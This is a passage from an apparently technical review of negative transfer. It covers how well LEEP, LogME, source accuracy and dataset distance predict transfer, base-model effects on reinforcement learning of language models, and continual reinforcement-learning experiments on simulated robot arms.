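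This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. There were only five tasks per model, and the gains are relative to specialised networks with other architectures. The paper describes ProFound's encoder as frozen during fine-tuning, in which case its features could not have changed. It also reports the same gains for both models on grading and tumour outlining, 21.23% and 8.99%, but calls them limited for one model and the largest for the other. Even if the figures are right, an engineer can calculate the distance only after fine-tuning, so it explains a result but cannot predict it. Before fine-tuning, an engineer can know whether the model was pretrained to restore images or to tell them apart, but this is a cruder guide. Huang and colleagues did train ProFound's architecture from scratch, and it scored 0.620 on grading, against 0.634 with pretraining, so pretraining on a poorly matched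 task gave almost no benefit but did no harm.

### Accuracy on the source task

Source accuracy, a model's accuracy on its pretraining task, is the easiest figure to look up. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* tested 16 image networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets. Jiang and colleagues summarise the result as a high correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks.

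The networks in that experiment had different architectures, and a better architecture may do better from any starting weights. ImageNet accuracy can therefore correlate strongly with target accuracy even where pretraining adds nothing. Similarly, MOMENT-S scored well on muscle signals mainly because of its design. To account for this, the researchers also trained each architecture from scratch.

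Pretraining accuracy also becomes a weaker predictor of transfer when it is already high. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 4,800 experiments with networks of 10 million to 10 billion weights and over 20 target tasks. As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on the target tasks levelled off. In some cases the two conflicted, and the best result on the target task required a lower pretraining accuracy. Language models show a similar conflict between checkpoints of a single pretraining run.

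A correct ranking of pretrained models may not show whether any of them will beat training from scratch. On the full COCO dataset, training from scratch beat both of Zoph and colleagues' ImageNet checkpoints.

### Distance between datasets

Tahir and colleagues proved that two tasks can use exactly the same features and still be arbitrarily far apart by several measures of the distance between datasets. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and similarity between source and target data seems a natural predictor of good transfer.

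Their linear model, with source labels s·x and target labels t·x plus noise, gives a simple case. The inputs x follow the same distribution in both tasks, so a distance that compares only the inputs is zero for every pair of tasks, however badly one transfers to the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another, does take the labels into account. Here it equals

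|s − t|² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. With s and t of length 1 and σ = 0.2, three target tasks compare as follows. The last column is the error of a linear head on the frozen encoder with plenty of target data.

| Target task | Divergence from source | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the source (t = s) | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite sign (t = −s) | 50 | 0 |
| Unrelated (t at right angles to s) | 25 | 1 |

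The task with the opposite sign is twice as far from the source as the unrelated one, but it transfers perfectly because the head only has to change its weight from 1 to −1. The unrelated task needs a feature that the encoder does not have. Making the target labels larger increases the divergence without limit, but the head still has only one number to learn. If the labels are −9s·x, for example, the divergence is 1,250 and the frozen error is still zero.

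The example is strong evidence against using such distances to choose a frozen encoder, but weaker evidence against using them for fine-tuning. In the same linear model, when there are fewer target examples than dimensions, the error that fine-tuning inherits from the source task is proportional to |s − t|², which is what the divergence measures. In that case, a greater distance means a smaller gain for target tasks of equal strength and noise.

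In real networks, it is also hard to decide which kind of distance between pretraining and target tasks matters. The atomic-simulation model without molecules in its pretraining data gave the better reaction profile, and the model trained on brain recordings did badly on muscle signals. Tahir and colleagues recommend comparing tasks by the features a model has learned, which requires running the model on the target data.

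### Accuracy with a frozen encoder

Training a linear head on a frozen encoder takes little compute and measures how useful the existing features are for the target task. Averaged over all the muscle-signal collections, the ranking of the nine frozen models agreed well with their ranking after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But an engineer has to choose a model for an individual collection, and there the best frozen model was also the best fine-tuned model in only 1 case out of 19, compared with about 2 expected from picking at random.

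Most of this failure comes from one model. MOMENT-B was the most accurate frozen model on 17 of the 19 collections and the most accurate fine-tuned model on none. If it is left out of the published results, the most accurate frozen model among the remaining eight was also the most accurate fine-tuned model on 9 of the 19 collections, which is well above chance but less than half. The frozen test therefore had some value here, but it also had a serious weakness, because the model that pretraining harmed most scored best on it.

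Image models can also rank differently depending on how much of the network is trained on the new task. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. In the 2021 experiments that introduced them, their encoders did worse than contrastive ones when the researchers trained only a linear head, but better when they also trained some of the encoder's layers. Fine-tuning can rearrange information that a linear head cannot use. *EMG-FM-Bench* recommends comparing models under the same kind of training that the final system will use.

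### LEEP, LogME and similar scores

Researchers have also designed scores that estimate transfer without training the network. An early one is LEEP (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020), which measures how well the source labels predict the target labels. Researchers compute it by passing the target data once through the source classifier, including its original head.

Suppose there are n target images. Image xᵢ has the target label yᵢ, and the classifier gives it a probability θ(xᵢ)_z of belonging to source class z. The calculation first builds a table of how often each target label y occurs together with each source class z:

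P(y, z) = (1/n) × sum of θ(xᵢ)_z over the images with label y

Dividing each entry by the total for its source class gives P(y | z), the chance of target label y given source class z. The score is then the average log probability that this table assigns to the correct labels:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ(xᵢ)_z

A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are more negative.

For example, take four pictures of tomatoes, two ripe and two unripe, and a classifier that knows only apples and limes. It gives each ripe tomato a 0.9 probability of being an apple and each unripe one a probability of 0.1. The table entry for "ripe" and "apple" is (0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45, and the entry for "unripe" and "apple" is 0.05. The total for "apple" is 0.5, so the chance that an "apple" is a ripe tomato is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. By the same steps, the chance that a "lime" is a ripe tomato is 0.1. For a ripe tomato,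 the correct label gets a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The unripe tomatoes give the same figure by symmetry, so LEEP is log 0.82, or −0.20. A second classifier that ignores colour gives every tomato a probability of 0.5 for each fruit. Its table contains no useful association, so the correct label always gets a probability of 0.5 and LEEP is −0.69. The first classifier is the better candidate, even though neither has a class for tomatoes.

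Nguyen and colleagues reported that LEEP predicted the final performance and training speed of transferred networks. When ImageNet models were transferred to CIFAR-100, LEEP's correlation with actual accuracy was up to 30% higher than the best competing score's. But LEEP requires a trained source classifier, which many encoders lack because they are trained without labels. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes this problem for models of 3D medical scans. Attaching a random classification head would not help, because its arbitrary outputs would hide the differences between encoders.

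LogME avoids the source head by using the encoder's features. It asks how probable the target labels are under a linear model of those features, averaged over all the weights the linear model could have:

LogME = (1/(C·n)) Σ_c log p(y_c | F)

p(y_c | F) = ∫ p(y_c | F, w) p(w) dw

F is the table of features, C is the number of target classes, y_c marks which images belong to class c, and w is the weights of the linear model. Averaging makes the score less prone to overfitting than taking the best single fit, because with many features and few images, some weights will almost always fit the labels, whether or not the features are useful.

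Tests of these scores compare the order in which they place the models with the order after actual fine-tuning. The usual measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, used a version of this measure that gives more weight to the best models. They ranked 11 image networks on up to 11 target datasets and repeated the test with networks pretrained on different source datasets. LogME averaged 0.534 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, 0.261 for CIFAR-100 and 0.214 for Caltech101, a small collection of common objects. Even with ImageNet networks, its results ranged from 0.852 on CIFAR-10 to −0.008 on flowers. Most earlier tests of scores like LogME had used only ImageNet models, so they probably made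 these scores look more dependable than they are.

Kazemi and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no target labels. The method has each network label the target images, trains it on its own labels for two epochs and measures how far its weights move. Less movement counts as better. The method averaged 0.458 for ImageNet networks, where it was less accurate than LogME, and 0.327 for CIFAR-100 networks, where it was more accurate.

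Results from medicine vary widely. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports results on two collections of surgical videos, where the task is to recognise the stage of an operation. LogME had a tau of about 0.83, but another score, TransRate, had a tau of about −0.19, so it tended to rank the better models lower.

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores meant to predict how well a base model will transfer, including LEEP and LogME, on eight kinds of medical image. They compared 12 base models for each kind, all with the ResNet18 architecture, so the scores could not benefit from differences in architecture. To get the real rankings, they fine-tuned every model, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each one. The scores agreed poorly with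 these rankings for all eight kinds of image, whether the fine-tuned models were ranked by accuracy or by AUC.

The scores also depended heavily on which images were used to compute them. For breast ultrasound, the researchers drew five random samples of about 27 images each, with the same proportions of the two classes. LogME ranked a model pretrained on blood cells first in four samples and last in the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last in all five. An engineer with only a few dozen labelled images could therefore see the same model ranked first or last, depending on the sample.

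Some of the disagreement comes from the rankings that the scores were meant to predict. When blood cells were the target, every base model reached an AUC between 0.997 and 0.999, so the order had almost no practical meaning. The AUCs ranged more widely on breast ultrasound, from 0.839 to 0.916, but there were only 156 test images. A model pretrained on slides of bowel tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUC, so no score could have matched both rankings.

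Claßen and colleagues also point out that none of these scores indicates when transfer might do harm. LEEP and LogME are calculated from the target labels and the base model's outputs or features, and neither accounts for how well the same architecture would do from random weights. They can rank base models, but they can't show whether fine-tuning one would be better than training from scratch. On three collections of abdominal scans, existing ResNet18 networks trained only on the target data did better than all 12 fine-tuned models. The margins were very small and the training setups differed, so this is not firm evidence of negative transfer. Still, even a perfect ranking of the 12 candidates would have left out what may have been the best option.

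### Reinforcement learning on language models

The choice of base model also affects how much a language model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama.

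The researchers traced the difference to how the models behaved before reinforcement learning began. Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack after a failed attempt, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so it has little to strengthen if the model hardly ever produces the useful behaviour.

To test this explanation, they first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained these habits, a step they called priming. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, as long as the reasoning showed the same habits, so Llama had not simply learned the solutions. Llama also matched Qwen's improvement after further pretraining on mathematical text selected for these habits.

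Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Spurious Rewards*, that some Qwen models improved considerably on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, while Llama models mostly did not. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce a large gain partly by bringing out abilities that a model already had, and a training method that works on Qwen may not work on another base model. This does not undermine the priming experiment, because the improvement there was in Llama.

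Llama gained less than Qwen, so it was the worse base model for this task, which is negative transfer only in the weaker sense. The comparison does not show that Llama did worse than a model trained from scratch, because it included no randomly initialised counterpart of either model. Such a network would produce meaningless text and almost never earn a reward.

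## Negative transfer in reinforcement learning

Llama gained little from reinforcement learning on Countdown because it seldom produced the behaviour that rewards could have strengthened. A policy trained on a different task can have a worse version of this problem, because the behaviour it has already learned may keep it from reaching the new task's rewards. Many of the networks that control simulated robots are small enough that researchers can also train them from random weights and check whether the pretrained policy does worse.

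### How a policy limits its own data

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and only the right-hand door leads to a reward of 1. The policy network gives that door a probability p, calculated from a score as in the shrink-and-perturb example. If the agent learned from labelled examples, each label would push the score up with a gradient of 1 − p. If it learns from rewards instead, training raises the average reward, p, whose gradient with respect to the score is p(1 − p).

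| Probability of the right-hand door | Gradient from a label | Average gradient from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

When a policy strongly favors the wrong action, labels correct it by a large amount, but rewards correct it very little. The correction from rewards has an extra factor of p, the probability that the agent opens the right-hand door, because the agent receives the reward only when it opens that door. An agent that learned to go left on its source task rarely opens it.

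The problem is much worse in longer tasks. If the reward comes only after five correct choices in a row, a policy that chooses at random between two options each time finds it about once in 32 attempts, while one that makes each correct choice 1% of the time finds it about once in 10 billion. Raising any of the five probabilities would raise the second policy's average reward, so it isn't in a local optimum, but the slope is so small that the agent can almost never detect it from its own data.

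In robot experiments, researchers often reduce this problem by giving partial rewards, such as a reward for moving the gripper closer to an object. An agent can still get stuck if its old behaviour gets some of the partial reward and it never discovers how to get the rest.

### Pushing after sweeping

Ahn and colleagues tried two standard algorithms on the simulated robot arm, and with both it failed to learn pushing after sweeping. Each algorithm trains an actor, the network that chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores its past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and gives the actor a bonus for varied actions. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, and limits how far each update can change that policy.

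The arm practised each task for 3 million steps, which was enough to learn the pushing task from scratch. Every weight was free to change, and no penalty kept the weights near their old values. The failure therefore did not come from a method that limited new learning to protect old skills.

*Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reaches the same main conclusions and adds tests on Atari games. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint and may differ slightly from the published ones.

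To find out how common such failures are, the researchers chose 24 robot tasks that the arm could learn almost perfectly from scratch. They sorted the tasks into eight groups by the first word in the name, such as "push" or "door". They then paired three of the groups (plate, push and sweep) with all eight, in both orders, which gave 39 ordered pairs. They ran ten experiments for each pair and algorithm, 780 in total, drawing the tasks at random from the two groups. In each experiment, they measured the transfer gain in final success on the second task.

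Negative transfer depended on the order of the tasks. With SAC, learning a pushing task first did little harm to later tasks, but pushing tasks were often harder to learn when they came second. Sweeping tasks made later tasks harder to learn and were also harder to learn when they came second, while sliding a plate rarely showed either effect. A similarity score that is the same in both directions cannot predict this pattern.

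Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC, both in the robot-arm tasks and in 24 pairs of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated tasks. The experiments do not establish why. One plausible reason is that PPO relies on fresh data, so an unsuitable policy generates everything the network learns from. But the robot-arm PPO agents also had smaller networks, a higher learning rate and no bonus for varied actions, so the algorithms were not the only difference.

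The choice of tasks makes negative results more likely. Because the arm could learn all 24 tasks almost perfectly from scratch, earlier training could greatly lower the final success rate but hardly raise it. The comparison also does not count faster learning as a benefit. The 780 runs therefore show that severe harm is common among these tasks, but not that reuse does more harm than good overall.

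### Reset and Distill

Ahn and colleagues then trained agents on sequences of eight tasks. They built a hard sequence in which six of the seven transitions had caused negative transfer in the two-task runs, and an easy one in which none had. In a third sequence, the order of eight randomly chosen tasks differed for each run.

Their remedy, Reset and Distill, gives the actor and critic new random weights before every task. Once the new actor has learned its task, a second network, the offline actor, learns to imitate it from recorded situations and actions. The offline actor never practises a task itself. It also keeps imitating a small stored sample of each earlier actor's behaviour, so that it does not forget the old tasks. Its loss is

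loss = Σ_new KL(new actor ‖ offline actor) + Σ_old KL(offline actor ‖ earlier actor)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two actors' action probabilities in the same situation. The first sum covers situations from the new task, and the second covers the stored ones.

The table gives the average transfer gain in percentage points. Behavioural cloning fine-tunes one actor through the whole sequence and penalises it for departing from its earlier behaviour on old tasks. The SAC version also tries out earlier policies at the start of each task.

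| Method | Easy, SAC | Easy, PPO | Hard, SAC | Hard, PPO | Random, SAC | Random, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −9.6 | −37.9 | −50.0 | −62.4 | −19.3 | −42.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | −5.7 | −42.5 | −51.3 | −60.8 | −27.6 | −43.8 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.2 | +2.5 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 |

The researchers built the hard sequence from task pairs already known to transfer badly, so its losses are not typical. The random sequence gives a fairer estimate for tasks like these, and PPO still lost more than 40 points on it.

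Reset and Distill should produce gains near zero because it learns every task from scratch. It avoids negative transfer by giving up any benefit from earlier training, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. Its advantage over training a separate network for each task is that it ends with one network that can do all of them. On the hard sequence, average success on earlier tasks fell by 0.8 points with SAC and 2.9 with PPO under Reset and Distill, compared with 50.4 and 33.1 under fine-tuning.

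Imitation needs plenty of data from the new task. Success fell as the number of recorded steps dropped from a million towards 10,000. Retaining the old tasks takes little memory, since storing 1,000 examples of each worked about as well as storing 10,000.

### Does loss of plasticity explain the failure?

Ahn and colleagues argue that loss of plasticity does not explain the failure on the pushing task, for three reasons. First, the usual signs of plasticity loss were mixed during that task. Many units were inactive and the feature rank was low, but the loss surface still had plenty of curvature and the weights were still changing a lot. Second, four remedies, each designed to correct one of these signs, left the success rate far below that of a network trained from scratch. Third, the same network later learned the window task.

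Disagreement between the signs is weak evidence, because none of them reliably identifies lost plasticity. The window result rules out permanent damage, but the network could have recovered some plasticity as its weights changed during the 3 million steps it spent on the pushing task in between.

The remedies also worked better in some of the longer sequences. Adding InFeR, which is meant to preserve feature rank, to behavioural cloning reduced PPO's loss on the easy sequence from 42.5 points to 7.5. On the hard sequence it reduced the loss only from about 61 points to 46, and with SAC it made almost no difference there. Loss of plasticity may therefore explain part of PPO's poor performance, even if it does not explain the failure after sweeping.

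Ahn and colleagues ran a further, more convincing experiment with Progress & Compress, an existing method that keeps old skills in one network and learns each new task in another. A small connecting layer, the adaptor, supplies the second network with features from the first. They ran the three tasks with and without the adaptor, and with and without resetting the learning network before each task. Only the version that reset the network and had no adaptor learned to push. The reset network that struggled with the adaptor could not have lost plasticity, because it had no earlier training, so the old features seem to have caused the harm.

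REFINE, by contrast, usually matched or beat training from scratch, although it also combined old features with a new trainable encoder. The difference may be because REFINE learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, where a head can learn to ignore useless features. In reinforcement learning, unhelpful features can also change the agent's early actions, and so the data it later learns from. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the adaptor experiment covered only one sequence of tasks with one algorithm.

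Part of the disagreement is about what "loss of plasticity" means. By the definition in *AltNet*, the arm's network had lost plasticity for pushing, whatever the cause, because a new network learned the task better.

### The critic

Reset and Distill resets the actor and critic together, which removes old behavior, old predictions and weights that have become hard to train. Its success therefore doesn't show which of these caused the negative transfer. Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, separated some of these possible causes by carrying over one part of a SAC agent at a time. They tested all 100 ordered pairs of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, including each task followed by itself.

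They measured forward transfer, which compares success throughout training and so gives credit for learning faster:

forward transfer = (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

A is the pretrained agent's average success rate throughout training on the second task, and A₀ is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. If the scratch agent averages 0.60 and the pretrained agent 0.68, forward transfer is 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. If the pretrained agent never succeeds, forward transfer is −0.60/0.40 = −1.5.

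| What the agent kept from the first task | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed | Pairs with no clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, with a new output layer | 0.06 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| Actor, with its old output layer | 0.12 | 37 | 1 | 62 |
| Critic, with a new output layer | 0.20 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| Critic, with its old output layer | 0.15 | 41 | 19 | 40 |
| Old policy for the first 10,000 steps only | 0.09 | 28 | 9 | 63 |
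| Actor, critic (both with new output layers) and early use of the old policy | 0.35 | 70 | 1 | 29 |
| Critic with all but its output layer frozen | −1.29 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The critic contributed most of the benefit, and the three effects (0.06, 0.20 and 0.09) added up to the total of 0.35. But keeping the critic's old output layer raised the number of harmed pairs from 5 to 19.

One reason for this may be that a critic learns partly from its own predictions. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the target for each prediction is

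target = reward + γ × (critic's prediction for the next situation)

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a critic trained on sweeping predicts a future reward of 10 whenever the gripper is near the hole. On the pushing task that position may be worthless, but the target for the step leading to it is still 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The old prediction keeps feeding into new ones until real rewards correct it, and meanwhile the actor learns to move towards the hole. A new output layer removes the old predictions while keeping the features beneath them.

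Freezing those features gave a forward transfer of −1.29, which means an average success rate of about 8% if the agent trained from scratch averages 60%. Performance was worse than training from scratch in all 100 task pairs, including the ten in which the second task was the same as the first, so missing knowledge of the task cannot fully explain the drop.

In the image experiments of Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, retraining only the output layer on the original task almost matched the baseline. A critic's task is harder because it has to predict the rewards of the current policy, so its targets change as the policy improves from a poor start. Its frozen features, however, came from a critic at the end of training. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that freezing increases the critic's errors and that these errors also hinder the actor's learning.

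### Exploration

The agent used the old policy for only the first 1% of training, but this helped in 28 pairs and hurt in 9. This is direct evidence that early data can change the result in either direction, although the average effect was less than half that of the critic.

These mostly positive results seem to contradict those of Ahn and colleagues, who also used SAC on simulated robot arms. The contrast is sharpest for ClonEx, a method by Wołczyk and colleagues that combines behavioural cloning with early exploration by whichever old policy earns the most reward on the new task. In their tests, ClonEx raised forward transfer to 0.54, from 0.18 for the best earlier method. In the Reset and Distill table, where ClonEx is the SAC version of behavioural cloning, it lost 51.3 points on the hard sequence.

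Some of the difference comes from the measures, because forward transfer, unlike final success, depends on how fast the agent learns. Ahn and colleagues also chose the pairs in the hard sequence because they had gone badly. When Wołczyk and colleagues carried over only the actor or the critic, their agents took random actions for the first 10,000 steps of each task, so the stored data always included some varied behaviour. This may have reduced the influence of behaviour learned on earlier tasks.

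Transferring one component of the agent at a time from sweeping to pushing would show which one causes that failure. The existing results suggest that the critic and the early data are the most likely causes, but they do not separate their effects.

### Forgetting skills before they are needed

A pretrained policy can also lose useful behaviour during fine-tuning because it rarely reaches the situations where that behaviour is needed. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and then put a cup inside. The pretrained policy opens the drawer only 10% of the time, but once the drawer is open, it places the cup correctly 90% of the time. Early in fine-tuning, the robot fails to open the drawer in nine attempts out of ten, so nearly all the data concern drawers. The same weights control both skills, and learning to open the drawer may reduce success at placing the cup to, say, 20%. By the time the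 robot opens the drawer 95% of the time, it completes the whole task in only 19% of attempts. It would complete about 86% if it still placed the cup as reliably as before.

The same thing can happen to a policy that starts out fairly good at both stages. If a few harmful early updates make it fail at the drawer, it stops reaching the second stage and gets worse at that stage through lack of practice.

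This kind of forgetting explains why a benefit disappears better than it explains why a policy ends up worse than one trained from scratch. A robot that has forgotten how to place the cup has to learn it again, but a robot that starts from random weights has to learn it too. The sweeping and pushing experiments also offer little support for this explanation. Behavioural cloning preserved the old tasks almost completely, yet transfer to new tasks on the hard sequence was no better than with plain fine-tuning. However, behavioural cloning protects behaviour only in situations from the old tasks, and the new task may depend on the same skill in different situations.

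Pretraining can also bring no benefit when the agent does not gather its own data. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) pretrained agents on 100,000 steps of random behaviour, then fine-tuned them on a fixed, more varied set of recordings. After 250,000 training steps, they performed about as well as agents trained on those recordings from scratch. Poor exploration during fine-tuning cannot be the cause, because both kinds of agent learned from the same recordings.

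### Frozen and learned visual encoders

In their experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues gave the robot arms object positions as numbers. A robot with a camera also needs a visual encoder, and an engineer has to decide whether to reuse one or train a new one.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, compared both options on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They froze the weights of a large pretrained policy that had already learned from demonstrations of all 130 tasks. They then trained a small second network, the editor, with reinforcement learning to change the actions the base policy proposed. Some editors received a compressed version of the base policy's visual features, which stayed frozen. Others had a separate encoder that learned along with them.

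The researchers trained each editor on 16 tasks and tested it on those and 18 others. They tried three ways of editing: replacing the proposed action, with a penalty for departing from it; adding a correction, with the same penalty; and adding a correction with a fixed maximum size and no penalty. All the editors in the table use the same single camera. Success is in percent, and gains are in percentage points over the unedited policy.

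| Editing method | Success on trained tasks, frozen features | Success on trained tasks, learned encoder | Gain on other tasks, frozen features | Gain on other tasks, learned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with penalty | 61.8 | 87.3 | +16.4 | +10.7 |
| Correction with penalty | 77.0 | 79.9 | +17.2 | +16.9 |
| Correction with size limit | 56.9 | 65.7 | +15.4 | +2.8 |

A learned encoder outperformed frozen features by 3 to 26 points on the tasks it was trained on. On other tasks, the frozen features did at least as well with every method. The frozen features come from a much larger network than the learned encoder, so this comparison is not a strict test against a baseline trained from scratch, and each result comes from a single training run. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between frozen and fine-tuned image encoders.

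Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist raised the learned encoder's success on trained tasks further, to between 86% and 93%. The editors with frozen features received only the main camera's view, so a comparison without matched cameras would have made the frozen features look worse because of the missing wrist view.

Freezing did far less damage here than in the critic experiment. The frozen features came from a policy trained on all 130 tasks, and the actor and critics could learn new weights on top of them. The frozen critic in that experiment had been trained on a single task and could change only its output layer.

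Huang and colleagues also tested pretrained editors whose encoders could keep learning. They compared editors pretrained on 112 tasks with editors that had fresh weights, training each on one new task, either putting a bowl on a plate or putting wine on a cabinet. They repeated this three times for each task. With the two penalised methods, average final success was between 91% and 99%, and the pretrained and fresh editors differed by less than 3 percentage points in either direction.

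Pretraining reduced the critic's error by about half but did not lead to higher final success. The fresh editors already succeeded almost every time, so the tasks left little room for improvement. With the size-limited method, pretraining gave an early advantage. After 10,000 updates, the pretrained editors succeeded in 94.7% of attempts and the fresh ones in 85.7%.

### Corrections that harm other tasks

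When Huang and colleagues trained editors on only two tasks, the editors raised the policy's success rate on those tasks from 18% to between 87% and 94%, but made the policy much worse on the 18 other tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on those 18 tasks for editors trained on 2, 16 and 112 tasks, all with their own encoders and both cameras.

| Editing method | Unedited policy | 2 tasks | 16 tasks | 112 tasks |
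|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with penalty | 23.0 | 5.4 | 40.3 | 57.6 |
| Correction with penalty | 23.2 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| Correction with size limit | 23.3 | 1.0 | 23.1 | 50.0 |

The first two-task editor caused failures in about 94% of the attempts in which the unedited policy would have succeeded, and the size-limited one did so in about 98%. With these two editors, more than 20% of all attempts went from success to failure, compared with about 2% by chance when the unedited policy is run twice.

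Broader training reduced the harm with every method. Longer training does not explain the improvement, although the 112-task editors did train for longer than the others. They already succeeded in 44% to 53% of attempts on the other tasks after about 51,000 updates, fewer than the 250,000 used to train the two-task editors.

One likely reason is that training on more tasks exposes an editor to more of the situations that come up in new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the visual distance from a new situation to the nearest one in training fell by about half, from 0.326 to 0.159. An editor trained on two tasks may learn a movement that works for both and then apply it in situations it does not suit.

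The size of the corrections also matters. Halving the corrections of the 112-task editors, without retraining, raised success on the other tasks by 3 to 9 points. Most of the size-limited editor's benefit came from a single fixed correction. Replacing its corrections with the average from its training tasks lowered success by only about 3 points, which is within the range of chance. The same replacement lowered success by 12 and 18 points for the other two editors, so they were responding more to what the robot saw.

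The harm also appeared with a different base policy and a two-armed robot in another simulator, RoboTwin. An editor trained on four tasks raised the success rate on those tasks from 74.6% to 84.1% but lowered it on 12 other tasks from 71.0% to 25.2%. Halving the editor's corrections reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

All these losses are relative to the unedited base policy, so they are negative transfer only in a weaker sense. The base policy's low success on LIBERO also depends partly on the test settings. The editors worked with five actions at a time, but the base policy usually uses eight, and with eight it succeeded in about 41% of attempts on the 18 tasks.

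To test for negative transfer in the strict sense, the researchers would have to train the two-task editors on a new task and compare them with fresh editors trained on the same task. They made that comparison only for the 112-task editors, whose final success was about the same as that of the fresh ones. Switching off the two-task editors also undoes the harm they cause, because the base policy's weights never changed.
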